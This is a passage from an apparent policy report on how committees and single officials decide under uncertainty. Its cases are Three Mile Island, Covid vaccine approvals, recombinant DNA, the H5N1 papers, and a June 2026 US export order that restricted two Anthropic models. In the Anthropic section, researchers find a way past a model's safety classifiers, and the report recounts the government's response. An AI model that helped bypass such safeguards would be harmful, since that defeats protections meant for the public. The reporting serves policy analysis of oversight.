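Later evidence mostly supported the decision. A British study of people over 80 found that peak antibody levels were about 3.5 times as high after a 12-week gap as after a three-week gap. A modelling study published in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2023 estimated that the longer interval had prevented about 10,100 deaths in England by September 2021. The policy became riskier when the Delta variant arrived. Early British data suggested that one dose was about 33% effective against illness from Delta, below the break-even point. The committee had already responded to Delta's spread in May 2021 by cutting the gap to eight weeks for people over 50 and others at high risk.

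### Why some of the decisions went better

Committees took part in all four decisions, so using a committee cannot by itself explain why some went better than others. The cases differed in how well people had prepared, what they knew, who was in charge and how easily they could change course.

| | NRC, March 1979 | SAGE and ministers, March 2020 | FDA panel, December 2020 | UK vaccine committee, December 2020 |
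|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Local five-mile evacuation plans, but unclear roles within the NRC | Plans designed mainly for influenza | Standards published months before | Established committee and vaccination programme |
| Data | Fragmentary and partly false | About a week old | Large randomised trial | Same trial, but no long-interval data for Pfizer |
| Who decided | The governor, on conflicting NRC advice | Ministers, with unclear objectives | FDA officials, after a public vote | Chief medical officers and ministers, on the committee's advice |
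| Could it be reversed? | Evacuees could return, but missed exposure could not be undone | A lockdown could end, but infections could not be undone | Authorisation could be withdrawn, but not doses already given | The interval could be shortened within weeks |

Data quality seems to have mattered most at Three Mile Island, where accurate readings corrected much of the bad advice within hours. But it cannot fully explain why some decisions were better than others, because the UK vaccine committee made good ones with incomplete data. Its members had a narrow question, a rough threshold for the answer and a policy they could adjust as evidence came in. SAGE's question was much broader, and each week of waiting allowed infections that no later decision could reverse.

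Four cases are too few to settle how much each factor mattered, and knowing the outcomes makes the successful committees look better than they were. The vaccine committees also had an easier task than the NRC, because they had weeks to prepare and did not have to find out what was happening inside a damaged reactor.

None of these committees showed that it could make a good decision within hours of an unexpected event. Only the NRC commissioners had to try, and afterwards Carter transferred that job to their chairman. AI laws could similarly let one named official restrict a model at once and have a committee review the order within days. Without direct access to the developer's logs, the official could be as badly informed as Hendrie was. The review would matter most if the restriction could be lifted easily, as it usually can be when a developer runs the model on its own servers. A committee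 would be better placed to make the original decision when the model's release date is known and the committee's members have already agreed what result would make them refuse the release.

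## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models about a day after senior officials heard that one of them might be unsafe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order under a procedure that required no formal approval from other departments. A few officials thus acted within hours on partial evidence, which is the main alternative to deciding by committee.

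### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set Fable's classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests, to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

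Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the White House learned of this on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express his concern. Other technology executives also raised worries with officials that week, a source told Reuters (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026).

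On Friday officials tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They later complained that he had been at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* cites a person close to the company who said that officials first asked for him around noon and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials in all, including Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

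*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the administration had given the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That deadline seems to come from Anthropic's account of the day's exchanges rather than from the order itself, which the company says took effect immediately. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

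### What officials knew and what they put in writing

Officials had Amazon's findings and at least one outside opinion on them. A White House official said the administration had checked the findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. It remains unclear which agency's judgement the order relied on, and how much of that judgement was made before the letter.

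Lutnick put much less in writing. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited a risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. But according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. Members of Congress had little more information. Six days after the order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe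 the order's legal form.

The reason given in the letter also differs from the reported one. The letter concerned foreign military intelligence, whereas a flaw in Fable's safeguards would worry officials even if the user were an American criminal. Fear of unauthorised Chinese access may connect the two. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists this fear among the reported motives, although Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries.

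### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic maintains that the bypass was trivial. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In a fuller post on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. It also said that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

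Officials thought the flaw was serious and Anthropic's response was worse. One told Axios that the company had known a bypass could happen and had released the model anyway. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic had said at launch that some bypasses were inevitable, and officials might have approved the release on that understanding, then changed their minds when they saw one.

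The comparison with other models is the best evidence on either side, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. If weaker models produce the same output, an attacker loses nothing in those cases when Fable is removed. But the comparison doesn't show how far a skilled attacker could have extended the technique. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release. Only the safeguards kept its dangerous capabilities from the public, so officials had some reason to treat a small flaw in them as a sign of larger ones.

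CAISI's opinion would help to settle this. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the protection that officials had found inadequate. However, this account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check it because CAISI has reportedly been told to stop publishing its reviews.

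### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can do this without first publishing a rule or getting sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to control goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

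Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick applied this "deemed export" principle to use of the models. A customer in Paris needed a licence, and so did an Anthropic engineer in California who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone. Even a list of verified Americans might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that customers had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, through which a foreign employee could use them indirectly.

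The legal basis was doubtful. Fable's users receive answers, never the model's code or trained parameters. The Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival could ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this weak because the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct its source code. The military-intelligence provision is also limited to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick had used it to cover foreigners from every country. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn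 the order.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

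Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. Users regained access to Fable the next day.

The new safeguard may not have been the only reason the government lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside government testers and a share of its computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but a company whose best products are offline is under pressure to agree to such terms. Outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguard and the commitments each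 contributed to the decision.

### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, Executive Order 14409 had set up the gentler, voluntary review of up to 30 days. The limit was 90 days in an unsigned draft, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Under the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design the framework. Developers and officials would together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

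OpenAI went through an early version of this before the framework existed. It showed officials GPT-5.6 and, at their request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

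Whether OpenAI could have refused is a matter of interpretation. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the process involuntary licensing in practice. Kessler gave this reading some support in July, when he told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

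On Monday 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported, and on Tuesday it briefed selected companies. It does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so companies outside the process cannot find out how it works. It is also unclear whether an allied government could count as a trusted partner. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it. De Mooy answers that export rules have long stated public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

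The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed which models it covers as an open question. By then the administration had added a separate voluntary accord, under which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed dates for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. These are checks by companies on themselves, and they do not cover when the government may withdraw a model or how a developer could object.

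### Judging the order

People make good decisions under uncertainty when they use the best available evidence, consider real alternatives and leave a record that others can check. The June order met some of these standards better than others.

The evidence was reasonable for one day's work. Officials had a finding from competent researchers and had asked a technical agency about it. The obvious next step was to test whether models already on sale could do the same tasks, since withdrawing Fable would reduce the danger only if other models could not. Anthropic said it had made such a comparison by the evening of 12 June. Officials have not said whether they also made one, or whether they had reason to think it irrelevant.

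Officials tried one alternative, asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. They could also have set a deadline for a fix while the company watched for misuse, or limited the order to the countries named in the regulation. The department showed that it could write narrower terms when it issued the exemption of 26 June, but by then two weeks had passed. If officials believed that any user might exploit the flaw, however, a narrower order would have left most of the danger in place.

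The order's best feature was that officials could reverse it. Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so access returned within a day of the order's withdrawal, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model. But customers could not recover the lost time. De Mooy counts a nineteen-day shutdown, which affected every organisation that had come to depend on the models.

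Secrecy was one reason the order did badly. A company cannot rebut evidence it has heard only by telephone, and a court or legislature cannot weigh a danger that nobody has written down. Secrecy also made it harder to dispel suspicion about the motive. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the order continued that feud. The Center for American Progress, though very critical of the administration, allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

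Lutnick revised the order twice in 18 days, which is quick. But he had imposed it "until further notice", with no expiry date or deadline for review, so Anthropic's customers depended on the outcome of the talks.

### What a standing committee might have changed

A committee with its own technical staff might have asked for Amazon's report and tested the same tasks on other models over the weekend. If its rules had required written reasons, members would have had to explain why a concern about military intelligence in a few countries justified a worldwide ban. Someone might also have pointed out, before the order was issued, that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

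The drawback of a committee is that the models would have stayed online while it met. A committee that met on Monday 15 June, three days after the letter, and reached the right answer would have prevented 19 days of shutdown if the bypass was harmless, or added three days of exposure if it was dangerous. If those two cases were equally likely, waiting for the committee is better unless a day of exposure does more than about six times as much harm as a day of shutdown (19/3). If the chance of real danger was only 10%, the ratio rises to 57 (0.9 × 19 divided by 0.1 × 3). The harm from help with routine bug-finding would fall far below either threshold. The harm from an attack that disabled a power grid or a large bank might exceed both.

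Those calculations favour the committee because they assume it makes no mistakes. Its members would have depended on the same report, NSA opinion and company. They might also have been more reluctant to restore Fable, since no member would want to have voted to restore a model just before an attack. A majority could therefore have kept it offline for longer than Lutnick did.

About half a dozen senior officials took part in the calls with Amodei, so the June decision had enough people. It lacked a published standard, a written finding and a date for review, and Congress could require all of these from a single secretary. An immediate order with a committee review on the Monday would have avoided the exposure and, if the bypass was harmless, cut the shutdown to about three days. This again depends on the committee having staff who could run the tests by that Monday.

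One case cannot show whether a committee or a single official decides better, and no committee faced the same choice here. The public still doesn't know how dangerous the bypass was, so it cannot judge whether the order was a false restriction or a sensible precaution.

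## Decisions about unobserved hazards: recombinant DNA and bird flu research

US officials had about a day to judge whether Anthropic's Fable was dangerous, while biologists and their advisory committees had months to judge the dangers of recombinant DNA in the 1970s and altered bird flu viruses in 2011 and 2012. But the biologists and committees couldn't estimate the risk from past accidents, because nobody had ever observed the disasters they feared.

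### From the 1974 pause to Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Some feared the work could create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. The usual host was a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met other leading biologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the danger. In an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July, they asked researchers everywhere to stop the most worrying experiments until an international conference could assess them. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

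In February 1975, about 150 scientists and several lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main rule that containment, meaning the barriers that keep organisms inside the laboratory, should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Participants disagreed about how large the risks were and expected the first estimates to be partly intuitive, so they wanted strict precautions at the start, which scientists would adjust as they learned more.

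| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
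| High | Work that might produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste |
| Too serious for existing laboratories | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs | Postpone the experiment |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Biologists at the meeting realised they could breed strains unable to survive outside a laboratory, which Berg and colleagues expected to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Anyone who developed a safer strain could then work with lighter physical precautions, so researchers had their own reason to reduce the risk.

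### The US guidelines and how they changed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976. An advisory committee, set up by NIH in 1974 at the request of Berg's group, did much of the drafting. The committee then advised on difficult cases and revisions, while the NIH director made the final decisions. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement in several respects. NIH could withdraw money from scientists who broke them, but it had no such power over private companies.

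Evidence soon began to favour looser rules. In 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA scientists put into it. The molecular biologists at Asilomar had admitted that they did not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory. NIH scientists also tested the danger directly in a maximum-containment laboratory, and found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus almost never infected mice.

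NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, exempting about a third of experiments, and kept loosening them until, by the early 1980s, most work needed only basic precautions. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, had enlarged the advisory committee and reserved about a third of its seats for people who knew about subjects such as law, public attitudes and the environment, so the committee could loosen the rules without leaving the decision entirely to scientists who would benefit from the change.

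### Did the rules prevent a disaster?

No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. That could mean that the rules worked, or that the experiments were never very dangerous.

Suppose someone in 1976 thought there was a 50% chance that the experiments were seriously dangerous, and that if they were, strict rules would have a 90% chance of preventing any accident. Several safe years under those rules should lower the probability of serious danger only to 47% (0.45/0.95). Safe years under loose rules are much more informative. If dangerous experiments had only a 20% chance of causing no accident once the rules were relaxed, safe years should then lower the probability to about 15%. These figures are invented, but the absence of harm over more than four decades of work under looser rules suggests that the original risk was probably small.

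The early caution could still have been a good decision, because nobody knew this in 1975 and the pause lasted only about seven months. The strict rules that followed burdened research more. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to use a British military laboratory to get strict enough containment. A rival team working with the new company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that oversight and innovation can be compatible. The insulin race supports this, but it also shows that regulation can favor whoever finds a method the rules barely cover.

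Critics also objected to who had made the decision. The scientists at Asilomar were judging their own field, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. The danger from weapons was already real, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to them. Laboratory safety rules could not have stopped that programme.

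The defence of the narrow agenda is that it let participants agree within days. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, participants discussed a much wider range of problems and drafted and endorsed 27 separate appeals, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, criticises the meeting for not producing a joint statement.

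Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board of residents in 1976, after a public dispute over a planned Harvard laboratory. The members, who included a nurse, a nun and an engineer, heard evidence for months and allowed the research with safeguards much like those the scientists had recommended. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry and offers the board as a model for AI. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, so the rules may have mattered less than that account suggests. Still, the board shows that people without specialist training can reach a workable decision on a technical question if they have months to learn about it.

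### The bird flu papers

By 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to learn whether it could become a pandemic virus naturally, but their findings might also help someone make one.

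The US government had funded both studies, but nobody dealt with the risk of misuse at the start. A scientist on the panel that had called for such experiments said these concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Officials turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) only when the papers were nearly ready for publication. The board was advisory and could not stop the journals from printing them.

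In November 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It recommended removing the details that would let others repeat the work, and announced the recommendation on 20 December. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members supported the redactions, but the acting chair, Paul Keim, told the Senate that the vote on redactions was split (*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, Keim, 2012). The journals and the researchers agreed to comply, and in January 2012, 39 flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in similar experiments.

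Other experts soon disagreed with the board. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries favoured full publication at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, which Fouchier and Kawaoka attended. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The health secretary and the NIH director accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

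### Learning or pressure?

The board had learned several things since November. Fouchier's revised paper stated more explicitly than the original that ferrets infected through the air had not died. *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (Yong, 2012) quotes Fouchier as saying that the board had misunderstood how lethal the virus was. Members also heard unpublished evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Keim testified that, after a classified briefing, many members thought full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse.

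Other changes affected the board's options rather than its estimate of the danger. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction was unworkable because no agency would take on sending the missing details to scientists who needed them. The briefing also warned of political trouble abroad if the United States withheld the results. On the first day of the meeting, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to look for such risks before funding research, and Keim said the policy had influenced his view.

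The six dissenters disagreed with the majority on a factual question. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's viruses spread that way and seemed as harmful as the natural strain. They also doubted that the data would help existing flu surveillance soon.

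One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, accused officials of steering the result. In a leaked letter, he wrote that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. He objected that the experts who assessed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and he called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012), which describes the letter, comes from the research centre he directed.

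NIH, which had organised the meeting, rejected the charge. Its associate director, Amy Patterson, replied that staff had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She added that many members had found the briefing thorough and that Osterholm himself had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

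Learning probably explains much of the reversal. NIH funded both studies, so its pressure alone cannot explain why members treated the papers differently. Even Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's. Keim suspected that the board would have rejected the original manuscripts again, even with the new evidence. But pressure could have decided the vote on Fouchier's paper, since the board would have been tied if three of the twelve in the majority had changed sides.

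Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against Fouchier's paper, later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget and the power to set its own agenda (Ehrlich 2014, *H5N1*). An agency would have only a limited part in discussing studies it had funded. Members could have chosen which experts they heard, although this would not have settled how lethal the virus was.

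Officials mostly tightened the rules for research on dangerous viruses, whereas NIH had steadily loosened its rules for recombinant DNA. The pause that scientists had planned for 60 days lasted a year. In 2013 the health department began to require that certain H5N1 experiments be reviewed above the level of the funding agency. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for a wider group of studies, although none of the accidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus. Even the 2024 version of the policy covered only research with government funding (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

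### How far the comparison with AI holds

Fountain's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026) presents Asilomar as a possible guide for AI leaders, none of whom wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists had a much easier problem. In 1974 no company was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, so the pause did little more than delay research. The bird flu dispute concerned two papers by well-known scientists. A frontier developer that pauses alone could lose customers and investors to its competitors. Oh's *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?* adds that each developer fears a rival will break any agreement and build a far more powerful model, and that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other.

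A recent pause in biology points to the same difference. In December 2024 scientists urged their colleagues never to create mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Our immune systems might be unable to fight them. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the moratorium's success to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, few people worked in it, and its pioneers were willing to abandon their projects. No investors had paid for the dangerous capability, and no state was relying on it to compete. Frontier AI clearly fails the conditions about investors and states. But one success cannot show that all five conditions are necessary, and the 1974 pause held even though many biologists thought they could contain the risk.

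Competition is a stronger objection to voluntary pauses than to a regulatory committee. A committee with legal powers could restrict every developer in its country, so no domestic rival would gain by ignoring the restrictions, though foreign rivals still might. NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines because scientists needed its grants. AI companies raise their money elsewhere, so a committee would need a statute to have similar influence.

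The people asking for restraint also differ. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) notes that scientists used to raise the alarm about new techniques, whereas the recent calls to slow AI have come from the heads of the companies that build it. These executives may be sincere, but a slowdown designed by market leaders could also protect their position. A committee that borrowed from Asilomar would have more reason than the biologists did to include outsiders like those on the Cambridge board.

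AI regulators could copy the practice of matching precautions to estimated risk, for instance by limiting a powerful model to vetted users at first and widening access as evidence comes in. They would have more trouble relaxing the rules permanently. The biologists' standard strain of *E. coli* was much the same organism in 1979 as in 1975, so each safe year was evidence about the next. But a new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, and the old model's good record is little evidence about those. A committee would have to reassess the risk with each major release, and might need to tighten precautions it had just relaxed.

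## Slow deliberation, deadlines and rules written in advance

A committee can fall behind AI developers even if its members think quickly. Besides discussing a decision, they may have to follow legal procedures, such as public consultation and hearings, and wait for data that nobody has collected yet. Replacing the committee with a single administrator would reduce only the time spent on discussion.

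### Where the time goes

Most US federal agencies have to publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and then publish a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict court review. A single official heads the agency, so leadership by committee cannot explain the delays.

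The NRC, the five-member nuclear regulator, is about as slow. Its rules normally take five to seven years, according to an NRC official quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026).

Licences for individual reactors also take years, but the commissioners' discussions account for little of that time. In March 2008 a power company applied to build two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the commission approved them in February 2012. The commissioners held a two-day hearing on the licence and voted about four and a half months later. Part of that interval went on a separate rule approving the reactor's revised design. NRC staff spent most of the time before the hearing on technical and environmental reviews, which required information from the company.

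Legal procedure added more time when the company NuScale sought approval for a small reactor design. NRC engineers finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, after 41 months. Under NRC procedure a design certification is a formal rule, so the agency then had to draft it, take comments and vote on it. The NRC published the final rule 29 months after the engineers finished.

Some data take years to arrive, however fast the regulator works. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found new safety problems with 32% of them, typically about four years after approval (abstract reproduced on *Hot Topics*, a medical college library's blog). AI developers have a similar difficulty on a shorter timescale. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology was, but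 says more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Deliberation is usually the smallest of these delays. In experiments, groups wanted hardly any more data than individuals before acting, and the FDA's advisers voted on the first Covid-19 vaccine after a one-day meeting. But when a decision is due within hours, talking can take most of the available time, as it did for the NRC's commissioners during the Three Mile Island accident. US law also normally requires a week's public notice before commissions like the NRC meet, though a majority of commissioners can shorten this for urgent business.

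### Acting too early or too late

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. The EU took a year, from call to appointment, to form the scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. The European Commission opened the call on 16 June 2025 and gave applicants three months (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, while applications were still open. By Epoch AI's 2026 count, the leading AI model changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change about seven times while the panel was being formed and about 15 times during a member's 24-month term.

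The comparison makes the EU look worse than it is, because the EU has to set up its panel only once and a new leading model may be only slightly better than the last. A standing panel can also examine several models in a year. Still, a government that waits for an incident before recruiting its experts could easily go a year without them.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A faster committee would reduce the pacing problem, but it would decide with less evidence. Collingridge therefore favoured decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved mistaken.

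Customers can come to depend on a frontier AI model within days. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, customers had already built it into their internal tools.

### The cost of a slow regulator

Delays in approving a reactor can harm the public as well as the developer. A 1,100-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 8.7 million megawatt-hours a year. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour supply that electricity instead, each year of delay adds about 3.5 million tonnes of emissions.

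People disagree about how much of the delay is the regulator's fault. Vogtle's reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and most of the delay came after the NRC had licensed them. The builders started with an incomplete design, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. But Westinghouse had redesigned the reactor's outer building partly to meet an NRC requirement about aircraft crashes, and a regulator's demands can make a project harder to build long after licensing.

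People have the same argument about medicines. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says the FDA takes more than a year on average to approve a drug, after more than a decade of research and development. It argues that the expense also discourages companies from developing new drugs. By this account, the final review takes less than a tenth of the total time, though the FDA's standards also determine how much evidence companies must collect before they apply. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* compares 12 FDA review divisions and finds that their performance varies widely. This suggests the slower divisions could improve, unless they handle drugs that are harder to review.

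The FDA has shown that a regulator can become much faster. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and the agency has deadlines for its reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees and deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

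### The 18-month limit for reactors

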